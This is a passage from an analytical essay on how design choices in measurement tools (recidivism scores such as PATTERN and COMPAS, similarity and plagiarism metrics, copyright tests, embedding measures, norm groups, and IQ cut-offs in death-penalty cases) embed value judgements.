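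### Leaving out facts that predict

The first version of PATTERN, in July 2019, gave points for a prisoner's age at first arrest. The Department of Justice dropped that item when it revised the tool after public comments, and none of the current 15 items replaces it. *The First Step Act of 2018* (Department of Justice, 2020) describes the revision process.

Whether such a removal is a correction or a value choice depends on why the fact predicted arrests. In the example of the divided city, a person's address predicts arrest but has nothing to do with offending. Leaving it out makes the instrument worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting offences, so it is a correction. Age at first arrest may work partly the same way, because a boy on a heavily patrolled street is likely to be arrested sooner than a boy who behaves identically elsewhere. But people who start offending early may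 also go on offending for longer. In that case, removing the fact loses information about offending, and defenders of the removal have to argue that it is unfair to hold what a man did at 14 against him at 40. Arrest records alone can't show how much each explanation contributes, so researchers would need other evidence, such as anonymous surveys that ask people about their own offences.

Leaving out race is a clearer example of a value choice. Adding race to PATTERN would remove the average gaps in the table above, since the consultants measured those gaps by adding race to a regression. But few people would accept a tool that gave Native American men extra points for being Native American, even if it were more accurate. PATTERN does have separate scales for men and women because, according to GAO, risk factors differ between the sexes. The developers therefore chose to use sex but not race,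 though both are predictive.

Current age has a large effect on the score. A man under 26 gets 35 points for his age on the general scale and 20 on the violent scale. Gerchick and Buskey point out that no man of that age can reach "minimum" risk on both scales, even if he completes 1,000 programmes. The scoring sheet confirms this. The best possible answers to all the other questions take off 22 points on the general scale and 11 on the violent scale, which leaves him with 13 and 9. The highest scores that count as "minimum" are 5 and 7. Men aged 26 to 29 can't reach "minimum" on the general scale either, because they start with 28 points and can't get below 6.

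The label "low" brings the same extra time credits as "minimum", so this barrier affects young men less than it first appears. But "low" ends at 39 points on the general scale, and a man under 26 gets 35 points for his age alone. Completing 11 or more programmes subtracts only 12. Among men with at least two assessments, ageing accounted for 32 percent of the average fall in general scores and 47 percent of the fall in violent scores.

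Removing current age would be hard to call a correction, because prisons know everyone's age equally well and age helps predict arrests. Gerchick and Buskey don't ask for its removal, but they want the Department to give more weight to things prisoners can change, since the law is supposed to encourage rehabilitation. That might make the scores less accurate, and no regression can determine how much accuracy to give up for a better incentive. Gerchick and Buskey go further and call every decision in PATTERN's design "a policy choice laden with values judgments". This is an exaggeration, because some of the Department's decisions only fixed typing errors in the scoring sheet.

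### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Even if everyone accepted the label and the inputs, a score might predict something else better than it predicts the label. Coston has devised a test for this. The tester names a permissible outcome, such as rearrest, and an impermissible proxy, such as race. The score should predict the outcome better than it predicts the proxy. The test concerns discriminant validity, the part of construct validity that requires a measure not to capture things it isn't meant to measure. A depression questionnaire that identified anxious people better than depressed people would lack discriminant validity.

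Coston uses part of the data to convert each score into two probabilities, one for the outcome and one for the proxy, and the rest to measure how far each probability was from the truth. Suppose a defendant's score implies a 60 percent chance of rearrest and a 30 percent chance of being under 25. He is 40, and police arrest him again. The squared error is 0.16 for rearrest and 0.09 for age, so the score predicted his age better. A statistical test then ranks the differences between the two errors by size across all defendants and checks whether the errors for the proxy tend to be larger. If they do, the score passes. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small to reveal a real difference.

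Coston applied the test to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with rearrest within two years as the permissible outcome. The proxies were being under 25 and being Black. Because there were two tests, a pass required a p-value of 0.025 or lower. The p-value is roughly the chance of such a favourable result if the score did not predict rearrest better than the proxy. COMPAS failed very narrowly for race, with a p-value of 0.0255, and failed for age with a p-value close to 1. Coston concludes that the age result casts doubt on whether COMPAS does more than identify young defendants, but stresses that the test cannot settle the matter.

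The age result is weaker evidence than it looks, because uncommon outcomes are easier to guess. If 20 percent of defendants are under 25 and police rearrest 45 percent, giving every defendant those same two probabilities produces an average squared error of 0.16 for age and about 0.25 for rearrest. Random scores would therefore also seem to predict age better. Converting the scores separately for each outcome, as Coston does, doesn't remove this advantage. AUC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, was slightly higher for rearrest (0.70) than for age (0.69).

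A second example, a model that predicts first-year law school grades from admission test scores and undergraduate grades, passed the test for gender and failed it for race. The same problem arises, since 93 percent of the students were white, but here the AUC is consistent with the test result. It was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for the grades the model was supposed to predict.

Someone also has to decide what is impermissible before the test can start. Coston does not object to age as an input and asks only whether the score contains anything more. A prison service that wanted to release its oldest prisoners first might not mind a score that mostly reflected age. The choice of permissible outcome matters just as much, because if that outcome is rearrest, an instrument could pass by predicting where the police patrol.

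## Similarity scores and the features they compare

PATTERN's developers had to choose between arrests and convictions, but both are events whose occurrence can be checked in records. The developers of a similarity tool have to decide which features make two essays or two songs alike, and they have no record or later event to check that decision against.

### Goodman's case against similarity

In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar means nothing until the speaker says in what respect. In "Respects for Similarity" (1993), Medin, Goldstone and Gentner give the example of someone who says that John is like Bill. A listener may have no idea what this means until the speaker adds that both are keen chess players.

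Goodman showed that counting every shared property doesn't avoid the choice of features, because every pair of things shares the same number of properties. Suppose each property is the class of things that have it. In a universe of three things, any two share two classes, the pair and the whole trio. In a universe of n things, any two share 2<sup>n−2</sup> classes, so by this count two copies of an essay have no more in common than an essay and a bicycle. Most of these classes are not properties anyone cares about. Goodman considered counting only the important ones, but importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, the pilot cares about a suitcase's weight and the passenger about its destination, so they would group the same luggage differently.

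Where a practice is settled, it can determine which features to compare. People at an airport, for example, know what they are there to do. Goodman agreed that ordinary talk usually makes clear in what respect things are being called similar, and in *Ways of Worldmaking* he described putting things in the right categories as "a matter of fit with practice". Two librarians who want to know whether two books belong to the same edition are unlikely to argue about what to compare. Plagiarism is harder, because a historian may object to a borrowed argument that a chemist would barely notice.

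Even a settled practice has purposes, and a developer who fits an instrument to the practice adopts those purposes. *Ways of Worldmaking* suggests that justifying tests of right categorization may mostly mean showing "not that they are reliable but that they are authoritative". A practice can also change to fit the instrument. Goodman thought laboratory measurements of how alike two colours or tones seem create a standard of likeness more than they reflect one, and that they then influence everyday judgments. Similarly, a university's teachers might well come to think of copying as matching words after ten years of reading reports that count them.

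Medin and colleagues take the criticism seriously but don't give up on similarity. In one experiment they describe, people rated a snake and a raccoon as much more alike when the researchers mentioned pets. They argue that people determine some of the respects in which two things are similar while comparing them, in systematic ways that psychologists can study. Software developers have to decide on these respects beforehand, and also decide how much to count features that only one of the two things has. If a 1,000-word essay contains 200 words from a 10,000-word article, the overlap is 20 percent of the essay but 2 percent of the article.

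### One sentence and three rewrites

The sentence "The old keeper lit the lamp because the ship was late" has nine sequences of three words. The table compares it with three rewrites. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and embedding distance measures how far apart two lists are. The last column is hypothetical and gives the order to expect from a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together.

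| Rewrite | Shared three-word sequences | Edit distance in words | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Because the ship was late, the old keeper lit the lamp. | 7 of 9 | 10 | Smallest |
| The old cook lit the stove because the bread was late. | 0 of 9 | 3 | Largest |
| With no vessel in sight by nightfall, an elderly man kindled his beacon. | 0 of 9 | 13 | In between |

The sentence about the cook is the closest to the original by edit distance, because it differs in only three words, but the farthest by embedding distance. The reordered sentence needs ten edits, five to delete words at the end and five to insert them at the beginning. Smaller choices also change the scores. With sequences of two words instead of three, the sentence about the cook would share 4 out of 10 with the original rather than none.

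Conditional neutrality holds for the two columns of counts. But Goodman noticed that stating the respect in which two things are similar makes the word "similar" superfluous. "These sentences share seven of nine three-word sequences" is complete without it. If a report converts this into "78 percent similar", it leaves out the respect, and readers may assume a different one.

### What copyright law counts

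US copyright law partly determines which features to compare. It protects an author's expression but not the underlying ideas, methods or facts. The sentence about the elderly man with the beacon copies the lighthouse sentence's idea, while the reordered version copies its words. A work infringes only if it copies enough protected expression to be "substantially similar" to the original. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a telephone directory did not infringe an older one, even though 1,309 of their entries were identical. The names and numbers were facts, and listing them alphabetically was not original. A program that counted matching entries would have found extensive copying.

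Courts disagree on how to compare what remains. Many follow *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), a dispute over popular songs, and ask whether an ordinary observer would think the defendant took too much. Others, especially in software cases, follow *Computer Associates v. Altai*. These courts separate a program into levels of abstraction, filter out what copyright does not protect, and compare the rest.

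Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, propose a formula for that last step. The plaintiff writes the shortest program she can that produces the disputed work with the original at hand. The defendant writes the shortest program he can that produces it without the protected parts of the original. Both programs get the background free of charge, meaning facts, public-domain works and anything else that both sides accept as unprotected. A program's cost is its length in bits plus the logarithm of the number of steps it takes to run. The score is then:

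derivation similarity = cost of the defendant's program − cost of the plaintiff's program

If the defendant's program totals 9,000 bits and the plaintiff's totals 1,000, having the original reduced the total by 8,000 bits. A score near zero means that the original was no help. Counting the logarithm of the running time discourages brute force. Running for a million steps adds only about 20 bits to a program's total, but searching through every possible text of 1,000 bits adds about 1,000.

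Scheffler and colleagues rejected edit distance because it measures how much someone copied rather than how important the copied part was, and because it does not distinguish a copied novel from a copied list of facts. A copier can also evade it by reshuffling or translating the text. Under their formula, a defendant who swapped the clauses in every sentence of a novel would gain little, because the plaintiff's program would need only one short rule to do the same. In *Feist*, both programs would be given the telephone listings, so they would be almost equally complex and the score would be close to zero.

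The formula also applies to ideas that people can express in only a few ways. In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), a court refused to give sweepstakes rules copyright protection because there were so few ways to word them. A short program can list all those wordings, so the defendant could easily reproduce the text without the original.

The framework requires the two sides to agree on the background before they start, which is difficult when they are disputing what the defendant was free to use. A judge has to do the filtering and decide how high a score counts as substantial. No computer can always find the shortest possible programs, so a court would have to compare the ones the parties submit, and a party with better programmers could shift the score.

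Scheffler and colleagues report that their method agrees with every past decision they tried it on. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because they already knew the decisions when they sorted each work into protected and unprotected parts. For *Feist*, they put nearly all of the older directory in the unprotected part, as the court's ruling required. They acknowledge this limit and say that courts must supply the framework's inputs. The framework is carefully built, but its neutrality is conditional on those inputs, which contain most of the disputed judgments.

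### How people judge likeness

Software might still be more neutral than a jury. Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *Judging Similarity*, asked 152 people to rate the similarity of eight pairs of images from 1 to 7, going only by the images. About half read that the second artist had copied the first, and the rest read that the second artist had not known about the earlier work. The average rating was 4.61 among people who read about copying and 4.28 among the others. The difference was clear for a pair of rug images and absent for a pair based on *American Gothic*. Without the rug pair, the overall difference could more easily have been due to chance.

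A second experiment, with 493 people, used one pair of photographs and instructions like those that juries receive. The average rating was 7.2 out of 10 among participants who read that the original photographer had spent two months preparing the shot, and 6.7 among those who read that it took ten minutes. Yet the Supreme Court held in *Feist* that hard work does not earn copyright protection. Information about lost sales made no difference to the ratings.

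These were short online surveys with no trial or jury discussion, and participants rated likeness without having to decide whether it was substantial. Even so, Balganesh and colleagues make a good case that jurors will struggle to ignore such facts, since US courts usually ask about substantial similarity only after hearing evidence of copying. A program that receives only the two images cannot take into account how long the photographer worked, which is a real advantage of AI-built instruments.

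It is hard to establish whether software then reaches better answers. *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (Yuan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) compared 51 listeners with software on disputes decided between 1915 and 2018 in seven jurisdictions. Participants heard the full recordings, heard the melodies alone, or read only the lyrics. They matched the courts' decisions more closely when they heard full recordings than when they heard melodies alone. The researchers had expected the opposite, because judges have traditionally given melody the most weight. At their best, listeners agreed with the courts 83 percent of the time and software 75 percent, a difference of about three cases out of 40.

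In *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?*, the forensic musicologist McBrearty (2023) reports much lower overall agreement between the listeners and the courts: 57.9 percent for full recordings, 57.5 percent for melodies and 51.5 percent for lyrics. The courts found no infringement in 22 of the 40 cases, so always answering "no infringement" would have matched their decisions 55 percent of the time.

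McBrearty also objects to the features the software compares. The melody software moved both tunes into the same key, removed the rhythm by giving every note the same length, and counted the matching pitches. It also ignored harmony. In the dispute over "Blurred Lines" and Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up", one of the disputed phrases is played over a stable chord and the other over a chord that leads towards a resolution. McBrearty considers identical pitches less alike when the harmony beneath them is so different.

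He also objects to treating verdicts as the right answers. He thinks the jury in the "Blurred Lines" case was wrong, so he would credit any program that disagreed with it. Full recordings may therefore have produced better results because they contain evidence that a bare melody lacks, or because they lead listeners and juries into the same mistake of counting a shared sound that copyright does not protect. Yuan and colleagues also left out cases that depended on whether the borrowed music was protected, so their comparison did not test whether unprotected material was filtered out, as copyright law requires.

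### When a language model has memorized a text

Authors who sue AI companies often argue that a language model has memorized their books and can reproduce passages from them. Researchers test this by giving the model part of a book, often 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), and calculating the probability that it will continue with the next 50 exactly. Longer passages are much harder to reproduce. A model that gets each token right with a probability of 98.6 percent has about an even chance of reproducing 50 tokens, but only a 6 percent chance of reproducing 200. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If the chance is 1 percent each time, a user who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting the passage at least once.

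Cooper and colleagues used this kind of test in their 2025 paper on extracting copyrighted books from models with downloadable weights. They found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 50-token passages covering 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book at least half the time, although the models they tested had not memorized most books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in June 2025, a federal judge in California concluded that Llama reproduced too little of the plaintiffs' books to matter, since even prompts designed to extract passages yielded no more than 50 words. The two findings are compatible because they concern different books, but they also use different measures. Cooper and colleagues measured how likely the model was to produce a passage of fixed length, while the judge considered how long a passage it would produce.

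Two European courts considered whether an AI model was itself a copy of the works it learned from. In November 2025 a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that a model's parameters contained reproductions of song lyrics, because simple prompts could make the model output them. The court considered it irrelevant that the parameters only encode probabilities. In the same month the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model that does not store the works it learned from is not an infringing copy of them.

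Like the three-word sequences in the table, tests for exact matches can miss copying when some of the wording changes. A model that reproduced a chapter but changed every tenth word would score zero on a test that requires 50 matching tokens in a row. A looser test would catch the chapter, but it would also flag more stock phrases that nobody owns.

### "Nobody chose the features"

Defenders of newer tools argue that embedding models avoid much of this problem. People decided that older tools would count three-word sequences and ignore rhythm, but an embedding model learns its own features from an enormous number of texts. These defenders conclude that no one's values can have entered through the choice of features.

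The argument is partly right, because an engineer who never picks features cannot pick them to favour a particular publisher. But the model is still more sensitive to some features than others, and finding out which ones takes extra work, as it did with the model applied to defendants' mug shots.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, explain why this matters when researchers use embeddings to measure things like novelty or creativity. An embedding combines the property of interest with topic, style, length and authorship. Even if a perfect model kept the property and everything else in separate parts of the list, the usual distance would add them together:

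(total distance)² = (difference in the property)² + (difference in everything else)²

Suppose two essays differ by 1 unit in their argument and by 3 in topic and style. Their squared distance is 1 + 9 = 10. Two other essays that differ by 3 in argument and by 1 in topic and style also have a squared distance of 9 + 1 = 10. A university that used this distance to find borrowed arguments could not tell the two pairs apart.

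Li and colleagues also prove that unlabelled text alone is not enough to isolate the property. If the hidden factors behind a text follow independent normal distributions with equal spread, rotating them into new mixtures gives exactly the same distribution of texts, so the data provide no reason to prefer the original factors. The training data therefore do not guarantee a clean separation. Real text need not satisfy the proof's assumption, which leaves open that some embeddings do separate the factors.

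Their own test illustrates that someone has to make a hard decision about which features are part of a property. They trained a score for gratitude on a collection of short comments and found that topic, measured by word use, accounted for 78 percent of the variation in the score. They treat this as a sign that the score depends on irrelevant features. But a measure of word use will also pick up "thanks", which is relevant to gratitude.

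Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers that proposed computational measures of social concepts. None fully showed that its measure captured the concept rather than something like topic or style, and only one fully showed agreement with an independent measure of the same concept. They argue against expecting larger models to solve the problem, because a perfect model would preserve all the information in a text, including the parts a researcher wants to ignore.

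Training can push a model towards particular features, but someone has to choose them. Larsen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGNS*, built a system that maps psychological questionnaire items by meaning. They say it places items according to their "objective statistical position" instead of relying on a researcher's interpretation. They trained a language model on sets of three items, two from the same psychological scale and one from a different scale, so that the embeddings of the matching pair moved closer together and the third moved away. The system's measure of similarity therefore depends on earlier researchers' decisions about which items belong together. A separate language model named the resulting dimensions.

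Larsen and colleagues then used the system to examine 31 anxiety items and 35 depression items from a widely used set of US health questionnaires. Most matched a single dimension, "Emotional Distress". This could be a useful warning that the two scales overlap, since "I felt indecisive" is on the anxiety scale and the nearly identical "I had trouble making decisions" is on the depression scale. But the researchers had tuned the map's dimensions and cut-offs against the same family of questionnaires. They also suggest that items that matched no dimension are poor measures. Such items could instead concern something earlier questionnaires neglected, and the map alone cannot show which explanation is right.

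When a language model acts as a judge, the prompt also determines which features count. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* compares prompts that researchers have used to get "fluency" scores for summaries in a popular test collection. The original human raters had scored fluency from 1 to 5 by judging whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, while looking at several summaries together. One later prompt added spelling and word choice and used a scale from 1 to 3. Another offered up to 100 points, and a third did not define fluency.

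Even a careful prompt does not ensure that a model scores the intended feature. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* reports that models often apply a criterion differently from how the prompt defines it and confuse fluency with relevance. A university that uses a model to score how closely an essay follows its source should therefore specify whether it means the wording, the structure or the ideas, and then check which of these the scores track, because the model will return a score even if the university does neither.

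## Normalization: turning raw totals into ranks and labels

A total of 11 points told Ross's parole board nothing until the firm compared it with other prisoners' totals. Developers usually make this comparison in one of three ways. A percentile is the percentage of the norm group who scored lower. For a decile, the developer ranks the norm group, divides it into ten equal parts and numbers them from 1 to 10. A standard score is the distance between a person's total and the norm group's mean, counted in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread:

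standard score = (raw total − norm group's mean) / norm group's standard deviation

All three depend on who is in the norm group. Suppose a defendant has a raw total of 28, and an agency can choose between two norm groups. Scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10. The labels come from COMPAS.

| Norm group's mean | Standard score | Percentile | Decile | Label |
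|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 79 | 8 | "High" |
| 24 | 0.4 | 66 | 7 | "Medium" |

The defendant gave the same answers in both rows. The label changes once the mean rises above about 22.8. It also changes if the mean stays at 20 but the standard deviation is 16 instead of 10, which again puts a total of 28 in decile 7.

A defender of neutral measurement can correctly reply that both rows are facts about a stated group. The total is higher than 79 percent of the scores in one group and 66 percent of those in the other, and anyone with the data can check this. This is also conditional neutrality, with the norm group as one of the conditions. But it helps the defendant only if the people who use the rank know which group it refers to, and if their decision ought to depend on his place in that group.

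### How COMPAS arrives at "high"

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, explains the conversion in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). An equation produces the raw score for general recidivism, which ranged from −2.84 to 1.87 in the company's norm data. Few probation officers would know what to do with a score of 0.3, so converting it makes practical sense. The software places that score in decile 8. Deciles 1 to 4 count as "low", 5 to 7 as "medium" and 8 to 10 as "high".

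About 30 percent of the norm group is therefore labeled "high", whether almost everyone in it reoffends or almost nobody does. Northpointe acknowledges that deciles "can only be interpreted in a relative sense", and warns that a low decile for violence need not mean a low risk if the norm group was very violent. Yet earlier in the same guide it tells practitioners that a score gives a person's predicted risk "relative to other offenders across the United States", even though each agency picks a norm group. The guide lists eight: prison and parole, jail, probation, and a composite of all three, each with separate versions for men and women.

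The labels depend on the scale as well as the decile. Decile 5 is labelled "medium" for recidivism risk, "highly probable" for substance abuse and "unlikely" for financial problems. There may be sensible reasons for this, since wrongly sending someone to a drug counsellor does less harm than wrongly calling him dangerous. But those reasons concern how people should be treated, which can't be derived from a ranking.

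Ties cause a different problem. On the scale for current violence, about 70 percent of the composite group had the lowest possible total, 8. Northpointe assigns tied scores to the lowest decile they cover, so in its published table a total of 8 falls in decile 1 and a total of 9 in decile 8. One extra point moves a person from the bottom of "low" into "high". The rank is accurate, because someone with 9 points did score higher than about 70 percent of the group. But an officer who sees a 1 in one file and an 8 in another will probably think the two people are very different.

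Deciles can still predict well. *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* (Lansing, 2012) followed 16,303 people on probation outside New York City for two years. The state had its own version of COMPAS, and the norms fitted its probationers reasonably well, with 34 percent rated "high" against an expected 30 percent. Police rearrested 17 percent of those rated "low", 33 percent of those rated "medium" and 54 percent of those rated "high", and these rates are more useful to a probation officer than a rank.

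But the rates did not hold for everyone with the same decile. More than a quarter of the probationers had broken traffic laws, mostly by drunk driving, and only 16 percent of them were arrested again, compared with 41 percent of the others. The scale substantially overestimated the risk for some traffic offenders. It also overestimated the risk for people in their mid-forties and older and somewhat underestimated it for those aged 16 to 18. Lansing recommended a specialized tool for drunk drivers.

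### Wisconsin compares its norm groups

Wisconsin's corrections department was using COMPAS with the composite norm group when it had to decide whether to continue. The privacy organization EPIC obtained the department's draft memo, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, through a public records request. The composite contained 7,381 assessments from 2004 and 2005, all from six other states. Each state's assessments covered only certain groups. For example, everyone in New York's was on probation, while everyone in Georgia's was in prison.

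The department compared this composite group with 17,593 assessments of people under supervision in the community and 3,546 assessments of prisoners, all from 2012 and 2013. The community sample scored lower than the composite on every scale, and the prison sample scored higher. The memo attributes this to the composite's mix of people. About half were on probation and a third were in prison or on parole, so a sample of only one kind was bound to look different. This explanation is plausible, although the memo is a draft and its counts of men and women in the community sample add up to 25,773 rather than 17,593.

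It recommends comparing people in Wisconsin with other people in Wisconsin, and adding new assessments of people about to leave prison each August. This would make the comparison more relevant, but it is unclear whether the state would use one norm group or two. If prisoners and people in the community each had their own group, about 30 percent of prisoners would be "high", fewer than under the composite, and more people in the community would be "high". A prisoner and a probationer who gave identical answers could then get different labels. If the state pooled the two samples instead, 83 percent of the group would come from the community, and prisoners would still score well above average.

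The yearly additions would also change what a decile means. If people leaving prison tend to have higher totals, a pooled group's average would rise every August, and a total that was "high" one year could be "medium" a few years later. Local norms are also not evidence that a score predicts anything locally. The lack of such evidence led Wisconsin's supreme court to require a warning to judges in its 2016 *Loomis* ruling.

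An official who wants to give scarce treatment places to the riskiest tenth of prisoners has good reason to rank prisoners against each other. But a rank helps a judge assess whether a defendant will commit another crime only if she also knows how often people with that rank reoffend.

### Choosing norms for Static-99R

Reoffending rates depend on the norm group too. The Static-99R scale estimates the risk that someone convicted of a sexual offence will commit another. In the United States, evaluators often use it in civil commitment cases, in which a state tries to keep a person confined after his sentence ends on the grounds that a mental abnormality makes him likely to commit sexual violence.

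The scale's developers publish reoffending rates for several norm groups. Routine samples represent people convicted of sexual offences in general, while high-risk samples consist of people already selected as especially risky. Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative-risk differences implied by Static-99R scores?* reports that in the 2016 norms, the five-year reoffending rate for a score of 2 is 5.6 percent in routine samples and 11.3 percent in high-risk samples. An expert witness could truthfully give a court either figure.

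The developers tell evaluators to use the sample that most closely matches the person, and they accept that this takes professional judgment, which leaves room for evaluators' loyalties to affect the choice. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts who do these evaluations. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting five-year rates from routine samples, while those who usually worked for the prosecution were more likely to favour high-risk samples and ten-year rates, both of which give higher figures. The preferences of evaluators employed by state agencies tended to be closer to those of prosecution evaluators, though state evaluators were also more likely to say they found it hard to choose a norm group.

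The survey can't establish that the experts changed their views to suit whoever paid them. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* mentions the possibility that lawyers instead hire experts who already hold convenient views. This makes little difference to the person facing commitment, because in both cases the norm group the court hears about depends partly on who called the witness, even if every expert is sincere and every figure is accurate.

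Some of this discretion is easy to remove. Palo Alto University also reports a recommendation to use routine samples unless there is strong justification for using high-risk ones. The two sets of rates differ significantly only for low and middle scores, so the choice should matter less for people with the highest scores.

Norms also go out of date. A later update lowered the routine rate for a score of 2 from 5.6 to 4.6 percent, and the rate for a score of 6 from 20.5 to 17.6 percent. The researchers thought changes this size were unlikely to alter many decisions, which seems fair, since choosing the high-risk sample has a much larger effect. Earlier revisions of the original Static-99 mattered more. *Field validity of the STATIC-99 and MnSOST-R among sex offenders*, a large study of people evaluated for commitment, found that actual reoffending was much closer to the 2009 norms than to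 those from 2003.

*Alice In Actuarial-Land* argues that the variation between samples shows the norms are not good enough to apply to individuals at all. It objects on public safety grounds, arguing that an evaluator who relies on the rates alone may overlook clinical signs that a man is dangerous. A defence lawyer could use the same variation to argue that the state has not proved its case.

### Separate norms for race and sex

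In the 1980s the US Employment Service openly used norm groups to pursue a social goal. It gave job seekers the General Aptitude Test Battery and referred them to employers in order of their scores. Black and Hispanic applicants had lower average scores than white applicants, so the service converted each raw total into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or "other"). The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* examined this practice, later known as race-norming. For one family of jobs, the 70th percentile was a raw score of 283 for a Black applicant and 327 for a white one.

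Both percentiles were facts about a group, but the service did not tell employers which group an applicant belonged to. The committee pointed out that an employer could easily assume that two people at the 70th percentile had the same raw score or would do the job equally well. Reporting the group would have corrected the assumption about raw scores. It was harder to decide whether the service should have used separate groups at all, and the committee illustrated this question with a small study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters.

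Half of the Black carpenters whom supervisors rated as good workers had failed the test, compared with 15 percent of the good white carpenters. A single pass mark would have excluded a much larger share of the good Black workers. But among the carpenters who passed, 38 percent of the Black workers and 13 percent of the white workers had poor ratings. The test therefore already overestimated Black carpenters' performance, and lowering their pass mark could have made this worse. The numbers are small, and the supervisors' ratings may themselves have been biased. Researchers later found the same conflict between calibration and equal error rates in COMPAS.

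The committee concluded that psychometrics alone could not settle the matter. It favoured keeping some kind of adjustment, because it thought groups already burdened by discrimination should not also bear most of the test's errors. Opponents, including a former head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, considered separate norms intentional racial discrimination.

Congress sided with the opponents in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Act forbids adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (*Unlawful employment practices*, 1995). The Wisconsin Attorney General, in *80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264* (1992), found from the legislative history that Congress had race-norming in mind. Legislators thus decided, for moral and political reasons, which norm group employers could use, and an employer who now ranks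 all applicants together is following that decision.

The ban does not cover prisons or courts, and COMPAS compares women with women and men with men by default. If the women's norm group had a mean of 20 and the men's a mean of 24, a woman with a total of 28 would be "high" and a man with the same total "medium", as in the table above. Someone who thinks a given total predicts less crime by women than by men might object that the woman should get the lower label, while someone who wants to find the women most in need of supervision, compared with other women, might approve. New York's version used a single set of cut-offs for everyone.

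COMPAS has no separate norms for race, but ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, suggest how much they would change the labels. Black defendants were fairly evenly distributed across the ten deciles, much as a norm group is by construction, while 29 percent of white defendants were in decile 1. About 27 percent of Black defendants and 11 percent of white defendants had a decile of 8 or more. Separate norms would have brought both figures to around 30 percent, mostly by moving white defendants up. The two groups would then have received "high" labels at similar rates, but if the original scores were equally well calibrated for both, a white defendant labelled "high" would have been less likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with the same label.

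### IQ scores and the death penalty

Ranks are easiest to defend as plain facts when the law requires a comparison. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability and largely left the states to define it. Alabama requires "significantly subaverage intellectual functioning", which it equates with an IQ of 70 or below. It also requires serious difficulties in everyday life and signs of both before the age of 18. Since "subaverage" implies a comparison, the general population is the obvious norm group. IQ scores are usually scaled to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so 70 is two standard deviations below the mean. About 2 percent of people score that low.

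Agreement about the norm group does not make the score exact. Someone who took many equivalent tests would get slightly different results each time, and psychologists call the average of those results the "true" score. The standard error of measurement estimates how far a single result is likely to be from it:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. With a reliability of 0.97, the standard error is about 2.6 points.

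Florida used to ignore the standard error of IQ scores. Freddie Lee Hall had seven admissible scores between 71 and 80, and because none was 70 or lower, the state's courts refused to consider other evidence that he was disabled. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court held that courts must take the standard error into account. If the range around a score includes 70, courts must let the defendant present evidence about how he copes with daily life.

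Someone still has to decide how wide the range should be. At about 95 percent confidence, the range extends two standard errors on either side of the score, so a score of 74 becomes roughly 69 to 79. At 68 percent confidence, it extends one standard error and becomes about 71 to 77, and a defendant with only that score could lose his claim. Justice Alito has complained that *Hall* does not settle which confidence level courts should use. No statistical formula can settle it either, because the choice depends on how bad it is to execute a disabled person by mistake.

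The Court had a chance to clarify the rules in the case of Joseph Smith, who confessed to a murder in Alabama in 1997. According to Good Morning America's *Supreme Court narrowly spares intellectually disabled murderer execution*, he took five IQ tests between 1979 and 2017. From lowest to highest, his scores were 72, 74, 74, 75 and 78. A federal trial judge called it a close case, considered evidence about Smith's daily life and found him disabled. Alabama argued that courts should look at the combined effect of all five scores.

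On May 21, 2026, the US Supreme Court dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) without deciding it. The dismissal left the ruling in Smith's favour in place, as PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* explains. Justice Sotomayor noted in a concurring opinion that all parties agreed there was no single correct way to weigh several scores. Justice Alito, dissenting, listed three acceptable methods: calculating a composite score, taking the median, or asking an expert where the scores cluster.

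These methods can give different results. Smith's median score is 74. A composite score is further from 100 than the average of his five scores, because scoring this low on five tests is rarer than doing so on one. If every pair of his tests had a correlation of 0.8, his composite would be about 72. The true correlations may differ, but a court that used the most mathematically rigorous of Alito's methods could easily get a score closer to the cut-off than one that used the median.

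A score also depends on when the test's norms were set. Average performance on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Someone who scores 72 against norms set ten years ago might therefore score about 69 against people tested today. US courts disagree about whether to correct for this.

Most people with a COMPAS decile face penalties much less severe than execution, but their scores have the same kinds of error. Suppose the total of 28 in the first example has a standard error of 4 points. The range within one standard error is then 24 to 32, or deciles 7 to 9, even if everyone agrees on the norm group with a mean of 20. A judge who sees only "8, high" would not know that the range also includes "medium".

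## The reference corpus in plagiarism and AI-text detection

A similarity percentage depends on the texts in the reference corpus, just as a decile depends on the people in the norm group. Turnitin compares essays with billions of current and archived web pages, previously submitted student papers, and thousands of periodicals and other publications. The "18 percent" a teacher sees on a report depends on that collection and on settings that someone chose before the essay was submitted.

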